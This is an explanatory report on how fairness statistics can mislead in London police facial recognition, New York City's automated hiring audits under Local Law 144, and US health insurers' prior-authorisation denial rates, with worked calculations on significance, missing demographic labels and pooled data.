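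A system can have a low error rate per face and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people and produce eight alerts, of which seven are false. The error rate is 0.07% per face and 87.5% per alert. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* puts the force's own rate per alert at 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. The rate per alert is better evidence of this large improvement than the rate per face.

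The rate per face also doesn't measure whether the cameras find anyone. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported that police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. Their false match rate per face was lower than the Metropolitan Police's.

Neither rate counts the people on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed or measures how much harm an error does. None of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the people, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. But in February 2024, before the period that the report covers, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes outside London Bridge station after a false match.

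### Whether eight out of ten could be chance

The force acknowledged that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people but said this was "based on a very small sample size". Its report added that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant", as quoted in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

A significance test asks how often a result at least this lopsided would turn up if there were no real difference between groups. The answer depends on the reference population, the set of people against which a group's share of outcomes is compared. If a share *p* of the reference population is Black, and each false alert is equally likely to fall on anyone in it, the chance that exactly *k* of ten false alerts involve Black people is

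C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* alerts out of ten. Adding the results for eight, nine and ten gives the chance of eight or more. When *p* is one half, this is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 5.5%.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares. The first comes from the 2021 census. The next three are the Black population shares of areas where the force used the cameras in 2024, taken from a London Assembly press release.

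| Reference population | Black share | Chance of eight or more in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All London residents | 13.5% | 4 in a million |
| Deptford High Street, Lewisham | 34% | 0.4% |
| Northumberland Park, Haringey | 36% | 0.6% |
| Thornton Heath, Croydon | 40% | 1.2% |
| Hypothetical | 50% | 5.5% |

Researchers usually call a result significant if its probability is below 5%. By that standard, the force's statement is true only if Black people made up at least 49% of the reference population. A stricter version of the test, which also counts equally surprising results in the opposite direction, lowers the figure to about 44%.

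The small number of errors does not justify the statement. Against a reference share of 13.5%, even four Black people among ten false alerts would have been significant, since four or more would occur by chance only 3.5% of the time. But a small sample can hide a real difference, as it can in a small firm's hiring figures. Suppose 40% of passers-by were Black and the system was twice as likely to flag a Black person wrongly as anyone else. At least eight of ten false alerts would have to involve Black people for the result to be significant. That would happen only about one time in eight, and the rest of the time the force could truthfully report that it had found no significant imbalance.

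The calculation assumes that the ten errors were independent. If several came from the same watchlist photograph, the ten would be weaker evidence than ten separate mistakes.

### Who walked past and who was on the list

London's population as a whole is a poor basis for comparison, because the force sends its cameras mainly to crime hotspots. For 2025, Garbett counted 145 deployments in wards where the white share of residents was below the London average and 86 in wards where it was above. The annual report attributes demographic imbalances in alerts to these choices of location, according to South East Londoner.

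Location alone is unlikely to raise the reference share to 44%. South East Londoner also found that almost half of the 2025 deployments took place in wards with a larger Black population than the London average. The rest, slightly more than half, were in wards where Black people made up no more than about 13.5% of residents. For the average across all deployments to reach 44%, the wards in the first group would have to average about 75% Black. In the three areas in the table, which critics chose as striking examples, the Black share of residents ranges from 34% to 40%.

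However, residents are only a rough guide to passers-by, and the crowd at a particular site could be very different from the people who live around it. Westminster, which has had more deployments than any other borough, is full of commuters and tourists. Busy sites also contribute more faces than quiet ones.

The watchlist also affects who gets wrongly flagged. A false alert occurs when the software matches a passer-by to a photograph of someone else, and these mismatches tend to be between people of the same ethnicity. Suppose 40% of passers-by and 60% of the people on the watchlist are Black, and the software confuses Black people only with each other and non-Black people only with each other, at the same rate per comparison. Out of every 100 pairs of passer-by and photograph, 24 (40% × 60%) are both Black and 24 (60% × 40%) are both non-Black. Half the false alerts would therefore involve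 Black people, and the chance that at least eight out of ten false alerts would involve Black people is 5.5%.

In that example, the software is equally accurate for both groups, but an innocent Black passer-by is still 1.5 times as likely as anyone else to trigger a false alert because of whom the police chose to look for. A non-significant result would clear the software but not the operation as a whole.

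The Metropolitan Police had committed to publishing a demographic analysis of its watchlists in the annual report, according to Garbett. But when someone asked in July 2024 for the ethnicity, age and gender of the people on ten recent watchlists, the force replied that it did not hold this information, because it deletes each list within 24 hours of a deployment. It immediately deletes the biometric data of passers-by who produce no alert. If nobody counted either group before deletion, the force had no direct way to establish the right reference share. The sentence about significance that the BBC quotes does not include a reference share.

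The force could delete individual records and still keep totals. It could count the watchlist by ethnicity before each deployment, where police records contain that information. It could also station observers to estimate the ethnic make-up of the crowd. Their estimates would be rough, but could still distinguish a reference share of 20% from one of 50%.

### Whom officers choose to scan in South Wales

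Figures from South Wales Police raise the same problem about a different decision. Its officers can photograph someone with a smartphone and search for the face in police databases. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the 2025 figures through a freedom of information request, and The Guardian reported them in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises The Guardian's report. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers chose to scan, compared with about 7% of the area's residents and 11% of the people arrested there.

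| Reference population | Ethnic minority share | How much likelier a scan is for an ethnic minority member |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 7% | (24/7) ÷ (76/93) = 4.2 times |
| People arrested | 11% | (24/11) ÷ (76/89) = 2.6 times |

Here there is a disparity whichever reference is used, though its size varies. Officers scanned 271 people, including 14 children. If their choices had matched the arrest figures, about 30 of those people would have been from ethnic minorities, but about 65 (24%) were. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

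Neither residents nor arrests are a neutral comparison. Residents include many people whom officers would never have reason to identify. Arrests are closer to the situations in which officers use the technology, but they also depend on police decisions. If officers arrest too many people from ethnic minorities, a comparison with arrests will make excessive scanning of them look normal, much as controlling for credit scores can hide earlier discrimination in a mortgage study. Arrests are also the wrong comparison for some scans, because about one in ten was for a suspected missing person and officers also used the technology to identify the dead.

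South Wales Police acknowledged that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and said it would keep its approach under review. It also pointed out that the number of searches was small and that officers responded to individual circumstances. A breakdown by reason for the scan would help test that explanation. If the disparity were concentrated in scans of suspects, for example, the next step would be to examine how officers form suspicions.

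### What laboratory tests add

Testers can supply the numbers that street deployments lack, because they recruit their own subjects and know who is on the watchlist. In a 2023 study for the two forces, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, sent 400 volunteers past cameras about ten times each, among crowds it estimated at more than 130,000 people. The test, described in the Guardian, used a watchlist of 178,000 images. That is about 20 times as long as a typical police list, which gave the software many more chances to make mistakes.

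Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reported no false matches at thresholds of 0.64 or above. At 0.58 and 0.56, false matches were more common, and significantly more of them involved Black people than white or Asian people. The software can therefore treat groups unequally, and the police rely on a high threshold to keep errors of every kind rare.

The force says this testing shows its system to be balanced at the settings it uses. Pete Fussey, a professor who studies surveillance, objected that the conclusion about thresholds of 0.6 or more rests on seven false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. His objection is sound. If a third of the people tested had been Black and four of the seven false matches had involved Black people, the excess would not have been statistically significant,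 even though Black people's risk would have been 2.7 times everyone else's. At 0.64, the test produced no false matches, so there were none to compare between groups.

Results also don't transfer from one system to another. After a trial in Essex, testers evaluated software from a different company, Corsight. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* reported that it recognised 94% of the Black men it was supposed to find and 86% of the white men, with no statistically significant effect of ethnicity. If that gap were real, the software would be more accurate for Black men, and wanted white men would be more likely to go undetected. With a watchlist of 1,800 people, the software wrongly flagged about one person in 57,000.

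Laboratory tests are the best way to look for bias in the matching itself because they show how the software behaves under known conditions. But they cannot show where a police force will use its cameras or whose photographs it will load into the system.

### Why the measures of fairness conflict

Even with complete data, a police force could not make every error rate equal across groups, because the base rate, here the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, differs between groups. Suppose the software flags 90% of the people on the list and one in 10,000 of everyone else in every group.

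| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passers-by on the watchlist | 100 | 20 |
| Passers-by not on the watchlist | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 10/100 = 10% | 10/28 = 36% |

An innocent person faces the same risk of a false alert in either group, and a wanted person has the same chance of being missed. But an alert about someone in group B is more than three times as likely to be wrong, because group B has the same ten false alerts but far fewer correct ones.

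To reduce the share of false alerts in group B to 10%, the force would have to cut that group's false alerts from ten to two while still finding the same 18 people. Innocent members of group A would then be five times as likely as those of group B to trigger a false alert. Finding more of the wanted people in group B would not be enough, because even with 20 correct alerts and ten false ones, a third of the group's alerts would be wrong.

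The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of listed people whom the system flags, and *f* the share of unlisted people whom it flags. The share of alerts that are correct, known as the predictive value, is

*tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *t* and *f* are the same for two groups, the predictive value is higher for the group with the larger *b*. The exceptions are systems that never raise a false alert (*f* is zero) or never raise a correct one (*t* is zero). Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, published proofs of versions of this result in 2016, during a dispute over software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The result also applies to lending when groups of applicants default at different rates.

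Eight of the ten false alerts in London were about Black people, but whether the error rate per alert was unequal depends on how many of the 2,077 total alerts were about Black people. If 40% were, about 1% of the alerts about Black people were false, compared with 0.16% for everyone else. If 80% were, the rate was 0.48% for both groups. Equal rates would be little comfort to Black Londoners if they resulted from the watchlist containing so many Black people.

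A law that prescribes one rate therefore decides whose interests count, even if its drafters don't intend it to. If the law required equal error rates per alert, a force could comply by adding people from group B to its watchlist. With 100 listed passers-by instead of 20, and the same ten false alerts, group B's rate would fall from 36% to 10%, even though the software had not improved and innocent people in group B were just as likely to be flagged. If the law required equal error rates per innocent passer-by, officers could still stop members of group B on much weaker grounds.

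The rate per innocent passer-by is the better choice for a legal limit on false alerts, because it measures the risk that the police impose on people they have no reason to stop. A reporting rule, however, could require the number of faces, watchlist entries, alerts, false alerts and stops for each group, so that readers could calculate any of these rates. British ministers have an opportunity to write such a rule, because the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, promised legislation and an independent watchdog.

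### How the High Court treated race

In April 2026 the High Court ruled on a challenge that Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had brought against the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy. They argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for, and so violated their rights to privacy, expression and assembly. The court found the policy clear enough. It noted, for example, that the force divides London into hexagons, scores each on three years of crime data, and treats the top quarter in each command area as hotspots.

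The court did not decide whether the system discriminates by race. The claimants had suggested that the policy might concentrate cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live, but this argument was "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted by the legal blog Inforrm. The court also did not consider whether any particular deployment was proportionate. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said afterwards that the judgment "shows that fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design", which overstates what the court decided about racial fairness. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

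In the same statement, Rowley gave a figure of 12 false alerts for "last year", compared with ten in the annual report. The two figures probably cover different twelve-month periods. He did not break the 12 down by ethnicity. On 19 November 2026, more than a year after the first annual report appeared, the Metropolitan Police listed no newer one on its facial recognition page. A second year of data could settle part of the argument. For example, if 16 of 20 false alerts over two years involved Black people, the probability of 16 or more would be 0.6% even if half of the reference population were Black.

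## Missing data and narrow coverage in New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish selection rates by race and sex for certain automated hiring tools. Employers can ask for this information, but many applicants do not answer, which is partly why the published figures cannot show whether the tools treat groups equally. Most employers have published nothing, and outsiders cannot tell whether they are breaking the law or the law does not apply to them.

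### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend candidates, if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The law did not define how much assistance is substantial, so the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, set the criteria in a 2023 rule. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

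The law applies to screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, but only for people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion. An employer that uses software to search a bank of CVs, or to choose whom to invite to apply, doesn't have to report on that use.

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates a rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios. For tools that select or classify people, the rate is the selection rate. For tools that give scores, it is the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the sample median.

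The employer must post a summary in the careers section of its website. The summary must include the rates and ratios, the size of each group, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, but it does not have to offer them another way to apply.

The law sets no minimum ratio and, according to the department's guidance, does not require employers to act on the results. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. Employers can be fined if they fail to do the audit, publish the results or give notice. The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

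### What 116 audits contained

The city keeps no public list of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one job. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Chance weakens this as evidence of bias, because a full audit contains 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations), and some are based on very few people. If a tool gives everyone a 50% chance of selection, a group of 17 people compared with a large group selected at 50% will have a ratio below 0.8 about one time in six. With five such groups, at least one ratio will be below 0.8 about 60% of the time.

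Earlier results look more favourable. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) collected 13 different audit reports, in which 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one ratio that low.

In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured a white group over a non-white one by enough to fail the four-fifths rule. In the other 59%, both the disadvantaged group and the group it was compared with varied. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women without regard to race.

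Many audits also lacked basic information or departed from the required method. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer started using the tool, although the law requires it, and in 62% they could not identify the job. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. One auditor, for example, seems to have ignored groups that made up less than 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group. Two of the tools were designed to detect signs of cheating, so a high selection rate was unfavorable to the group.

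It was also difficult to compare results from one year to the next. Employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The researchers dropped one report from their data because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. The law only requires employers to publish their most recent audit, so replacing the old one appears to be legal. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

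### How far missing labels could move a ratio

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Several audits lacked this information for a large majority of applicants. The city does not allow auditors to infer the missing information, so they leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many they left out.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could change each result. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have no label. If all *x* belonged to the group, its selection rate would be somewhere between

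*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The first figure is correct if the tool rejected all the unlabelled applicants, and the second if it selected them all. Dividing each by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a lower and an upper bound for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 90 of the 200 applicants known to belong to a group, another 100 applicants have no group label, and the comparison group's selection rate is 50%.

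| | Calculation | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 90/200 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Lower bound | 90/300 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Upper bound | 190/300 | 63.3% | 1.27 |

The reported ratio of 0.90 is well above 0.8, but the data are consistent with either a large disadvantage or a clear advantage for the group.

Even a small share of missing labels can make impact ratios uncertain, especially for smaller groups. The city's rule includes a sample audit in which fewer than one in ten applicants have no label. Black applicants in the sample have an impact ratio of 0.84, but the same formula gives bounds of 0.51 and 1.27, because there are 250 unlabelled people and only 390 known Black applicants.

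Across the real audits that disclosed how many labels were missing, 70% of the lower bounds were below 0.8. That figure rests on the extreme assumption that all the unlabelled applicants belong to whichever group is being assessed, which cannot be true of every group at once. When the researchers made the milder assumption that the unlabelled applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the labelled ones, the share fell to 28%. In the worked example, if the group made up half of the labelled applicants, it would be assigned 50 of the 100 unlabelled ones, and the bounds would narrow to 0.72 and 1.12.

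Neither percentage estimates how many tools have a ratio below 0.8. The 70% figure shows how often the audits cannot rule out such a ratio, partly because a few blank forms can make almost any ratio possible for a tiny group. The 28% figure still assumes that the tool rejected every unlabelled applicant counted in the group. It may also be too low, since people who expect discrimination might be more likely to leave the question blank. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on collecting demographic data and concluded that the unlabelled applicants were unlikely to have the same demographic mix as the labelled ones.

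Auditors could narrow the range without learning anyone's race, because the tool's records show how many unlabelled applicants it selected. Suppose it selected 45 of the 100 in the example. The group's rate would be lowest if it included all 55 rejected applicants and none of the selected ones, which gives 90/255, or 35.3%. It would be highest if it included all 45 selected applicants and none of the rejected ones, which gives 135/245, or 55.1%. The impact ratio would then be between 0.71 and 1.10, instead of between 0.60 and 1.27. These calculations keep the comparison group's rate at 50%, although some unlabelled applicants could belong to that group too. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to report the selection rate of unlabelled applicants, which Local Law 144 does not require.

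### Pooled and invented data

Even a complete audit can also reveal little about the employer that posts it. The rule lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers need not have been hiring for similar jobs, and the rule sets no minimum for how much of the data each must supply.

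Suppose an employer's tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.60. The auditor pools these results with those of other employers, whose tools advanced half of 4,900 men and half of 4,900 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 49.6% for women, so the employer can post a ratio of 0.99. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

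Pooling across jobs can hide differences in the same way. A tool might advance 50% of men and 30% of women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for nursing jobs. If half of each group applied for each type of job, both groups would advance at 40% overall, and the combined ratio would be 1.0. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

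Pooling helps small employers, but the pooled figures describe the tool's average effect across its customers. An employer could publish them alongside its own numbers.

Pooling may also explain why different companies posted identical results. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same underlying analyses of tools sold by HireVue, a vendor of hiring software. DCI Consulting Group carried out all of these audits. Gerchick and colleagues could not establish the cause of the overlap and did not conclude that anyone had broken the rules. An applicant comparing the audits might think they provided independent evidence about each company.

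Other audits used test data instead of data on real applicants. An employer may do this if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the department has not defined that phrase or set any standards for test data. Of the 44 reports, 75% used records of actual use and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the other 9% used.

One auditor created test data by generating applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores have no connection with race or sex, so with enough of them the rates will be nearly equal regardless of how the real tool behaves. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. One audit based only on test data presented its results on a colour-coded dashboard, where every result was green.

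The department's guidance also suggests that employers that don't collect demographic data use test data. An employer that never asks applicants about race and sex may therefore be able to publish an audit of artificial data, avoiding an uncomfortable result it might have had to publish if it had asked.

### Small groups and the median score

Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must still publish the group's size and rate and explain the omission, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. Auditors often omitted ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants.

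The option is reasonable when a group is too small for a meaningful result. In the city's sample audit, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 in this group, which made up 0.7% of the 2,571 labelled applicants. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

However, a minimum percentage is a poor test of whether a figure is reliable, and a minimum number of people would be better. The auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900 in an audit of 100,000 people, though that group is large enough for a stable rate, but would have to include a group of four in an audit of 168. In the city's sample audit of that size, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median. Their ratio is 1.00, but it would be 0.67 if only two had.

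The scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median, creates a different problem because employers may not use the median as their cutoff. An employer might interview only the top 5% of applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply. Half of the men score 90 and half score 40, while half of the women score 60 and half score 50. The median is 55, so men and women have the same scoring rate, but everyone in the top 5% is a man.

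| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 (men) |
| 55, the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 (equal) |
| 80 | 50 | 0 | 0.00 (women) |

The audit would report that men and women scored above the median at equal rates. But an employer with a cut-off score of 80 would reject every woman, and one with a cut-off of 45 would reject half of the men and none of the women.

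The auditing company Holistic AI warned the department about this weakness before it adopted the rule. In a comment that appears on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the company said the metric could be misleading when scores cluster around two values. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores. That would help even if an employer's cut-off varied by job, but it would require longer tables and work badly for small groups.

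### How employers decide whether the law covers them

These problems affect only the employers that publish an audit, and few do. Soon after enforcement began, *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) reported that a search had found audit results from only five companies. Wright and colleagues then organised a larger search, in which 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

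The students could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use an automated tool, might use one that falls outside the law's definition, or might be ignoring its obligations. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that complied, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance because they do not know how many employers the law covers.

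Much of the uncertainty comes from the definition of substantial assistance, which depends on how an employer uses the software. A company that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and two interviews 30% each would need an audit. A second company that uses the same tool but weights all three equally may not need one, because the score counts for no more than any other criterion. A third might assign no weights and leave its recruiters to form an overall impression. Outsiders cannot check which of these descriptions fits a given company, and the law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt.

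Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, traced the narrow definition to industry lobbying. They interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023 and concluded that most companies considered their tools exempt. They also noted that the definition covers only software in which a computer helps set the weight of each factor. If staff set all the weights by hand, the tool is outside Local Law 144, even if they chose the weights to discriminate.

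Employers that accepted they were covered could still lack the data an audit needs, because they often lease their tools and the vendor may hold it. The law places its duties on employers because the city may have no jurisdiction over vendors based elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had great trouble getting data from both employers and vendors.

Mortgage disclosure rules apply however lenders reach their decisions, so lenders don't decide for themselves whether they are covered. A hiring law could likewise cover every employer above a certain size, or every tool that scores or ranks applicants. This would raise costs and cover tools that have little influence on decisions, but employers could no longer avoid reporting by describing their use of a score differently.

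### The state's review and enforcement since

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the comptroller's December 2025 report, the department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 information line never reached the department.

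Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They write for DCI, the firm that carried out the audits with identical results and has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. These violations were not proven, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on the department's checks.

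The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so every one of them had posted something. The department's review of their audits could not have identified an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because the department had rarely looked for violations itself and had received few complaints through a system that lost most of the test calls. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to route complaints properly, use the city's technical experts and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate why complaints were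 so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints.

Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller's staff later concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025, and the comptroller's review described such actions as rare.

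Enforcement may become stricter under the department's current commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine appeared at a City Council hearing on AI in October, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described his strategy as emphasising enforcement of existing laws. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how automated employment tools affect employees.

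### Why an employer might not publish

Missing audits can have innocent explanations. Wright and colleagues note that an employer may not have heard of the law, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have posted an audit where the students did not find it. These explanations were more plausible in the law's first months than they are in late 2026.

Employers have also objected to the cost and delay. During the consultation on the rule, the hospital system NYU Langone Health said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and could not process them without data analytics. It argued that waiting ten business days before using a tool would prolong staff shortages. The department's later guidance lets an employer post one general notice on its website and, ten business days later, use the tool for any job, which removes most of this problem.

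Another commenter objected that the law singles out software when ordinary recruiters may be worse. In his account, a recruiter glances at a CV for ten seconds, decides on instinct and records no reason. An employer that replaced its software with such recruiters would no longer have to publish anything, even if its decisions became more biased. This is a good reason to extend the law to all selection methods rather than exempt software.

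Legal risk is the most serious reason for employers not to publish their audits. A low ratio gives rejected applicants and their lawyers evidence that might otherwise be hard to get. Wright and colleagues calculated that fines for violating Local Law 144 could reach at most $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Federal regulators also haven't promised that they won't use a published audit against an employer. If the city rarely enforces the law, a cautious lawyer might reasonably consider publishing riskier than violating it.

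That fear is easy to exaggerate. A pooled ratio is weak evidence against any one employer. Many of the employers that published audits disclosed at least one ratio below 0.8. Even if an employer publishes nothing, a court could order it to hand over the underlying records. The risk from federal agencies, though not from private lawsuits, has also fallen as the Trump administration has turned against disparate-impact claims. The former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) criticises this change in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*.

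Even an exaggerated fear can distort the published results. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 loses little by posting it, while one with a ratio of 0.50 has a strong reason to decide that its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion to make this decision may explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8. The published audits are therefore not representative of the missing ones, and a larger collection of voluntary disclosures would have the same bias.

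A promise not to use published audits in court would encourage more employers to publish them, but it would take evidence away from the applicants the law is supposed to protect. Gerchick and colleagues propose instead that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a covered tool. Registration would work better if employers also had to list the tools they consider exempt and give their reasons. The agency could then check those reasons, and an employer that used a scoring tool but was not on the register would be in clear violation.

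## What averages hide in health insurers' denial rates

New York employers could avoid publishing an audit by deciding that the law did not cover their software. American health insurers have less discretion, because a federal rule specifies the markets where they must publish how often they refuse to cover treatment. But each insurer publishes one average for all its patients and almost all medical services. A second rule would have required separate results for poorer and disabled patients in some plans, but the government stopped enforcing it in 2025 and withdrew it in 2026.

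### How prior authorisation works

Prior authorisation means that an insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. A doctor or hospital sends a request, and the insurer checks it against its coverage criteria. If the insurer refuses, the patient or the doctor can appeal. Insurers use the process to avoid paying for care of little value and to hold down costs, but it can delay or block care that patients need. In July 2025, 24% of insured adults told the health research organisation KFF that their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or drug in the past two years.

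Software can compare a request with the insurer's criteria, approve it at once, or pass it to staff with a recommendation. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the median decision took about a day and suggested that growing use of AI and electronic systems was part of the reason. In June 2025 a group of insurers promised to expand real-time approvals by 2027.

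Few people worry about faster approvals, but AI's role in denials has led to class-action lawsuits. Patil and Graham report in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that members of Congress from both parties wrote to the government in 2024, asking it to prohibit the use of AI in denials until it had reviewed the systems. The hospital trade group FAH (2025) said AI could find the errors behind wrongful denials or make existing problems worse.

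### Two rules from 2024

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public insurance programmes, issued both rules in 2024. The first applies to three large markets: Medicare Advantage, the private plans for people in Medicare, the programme for older and disabled Americans; Medicaid managed care, the private plans for people on low incomes; and HealthCare.gov, where people buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act (ACA).

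The second rule applied only to Medicare Advantage. It required each plan to publish a yearly analysis of how prior authorisation affected three groups: people who receive a low-income subsidy for drug costs, people who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, and people with a disability.

| | Overall rates | Analysis by patient group |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, HealthCare.gov | Medicare Advantage |
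| Unit of reporting in Medicare Advantage | Contract, which can combine many plans | Individual plan |
| Breakdown by patient group | None | Low income, Medicaid eligibility, disability |
| Breakdown by service | None | None |
| Status | First figures due 31 March 2026 | Withdrawn April 2026 |

Neither rule required insurers to report results by race. Both left out prescription drugs, though the first is now likely to include them.

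### What insurers reported for 2025

KFF collected the first year's figures from the websites of 14 large insurers, which together cover about 71 million people in the three markets.

| Market | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Lowest and highest insurer (standard requests) | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | Elevance 5%, UnitedHealth 17% | 67% |
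| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | L.A. Care 2%, Independence 23% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov | 18% | 16% | GuideWell 3%, Centene 25% | 43% |

Patients and doctors rarely appeal, and they may choose the cases they are most likely to win, so the 67% does not mean that two thirds of Medicare Advantage denials were wrong. An insurer may also reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing document. Medicare Advantage plans also have reason to reconsider carefully, because any denial they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer. This does not happen automatically in the other two markets.

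Readers cannot work out how many requests an insurer finally refused without knowing the number of appeals. Suppose an insurer denies 120 of 1,000 requests and overturns two thirds of the denials that patients appeal. If patients appeal all 120, the insurer reverses 80 and the final denial rate is 4%. If they appeal only six, it reverses four and the final rate is 11.6%. The insurer would publish a 12% denial rate and a 67% overturn rate in both cases.

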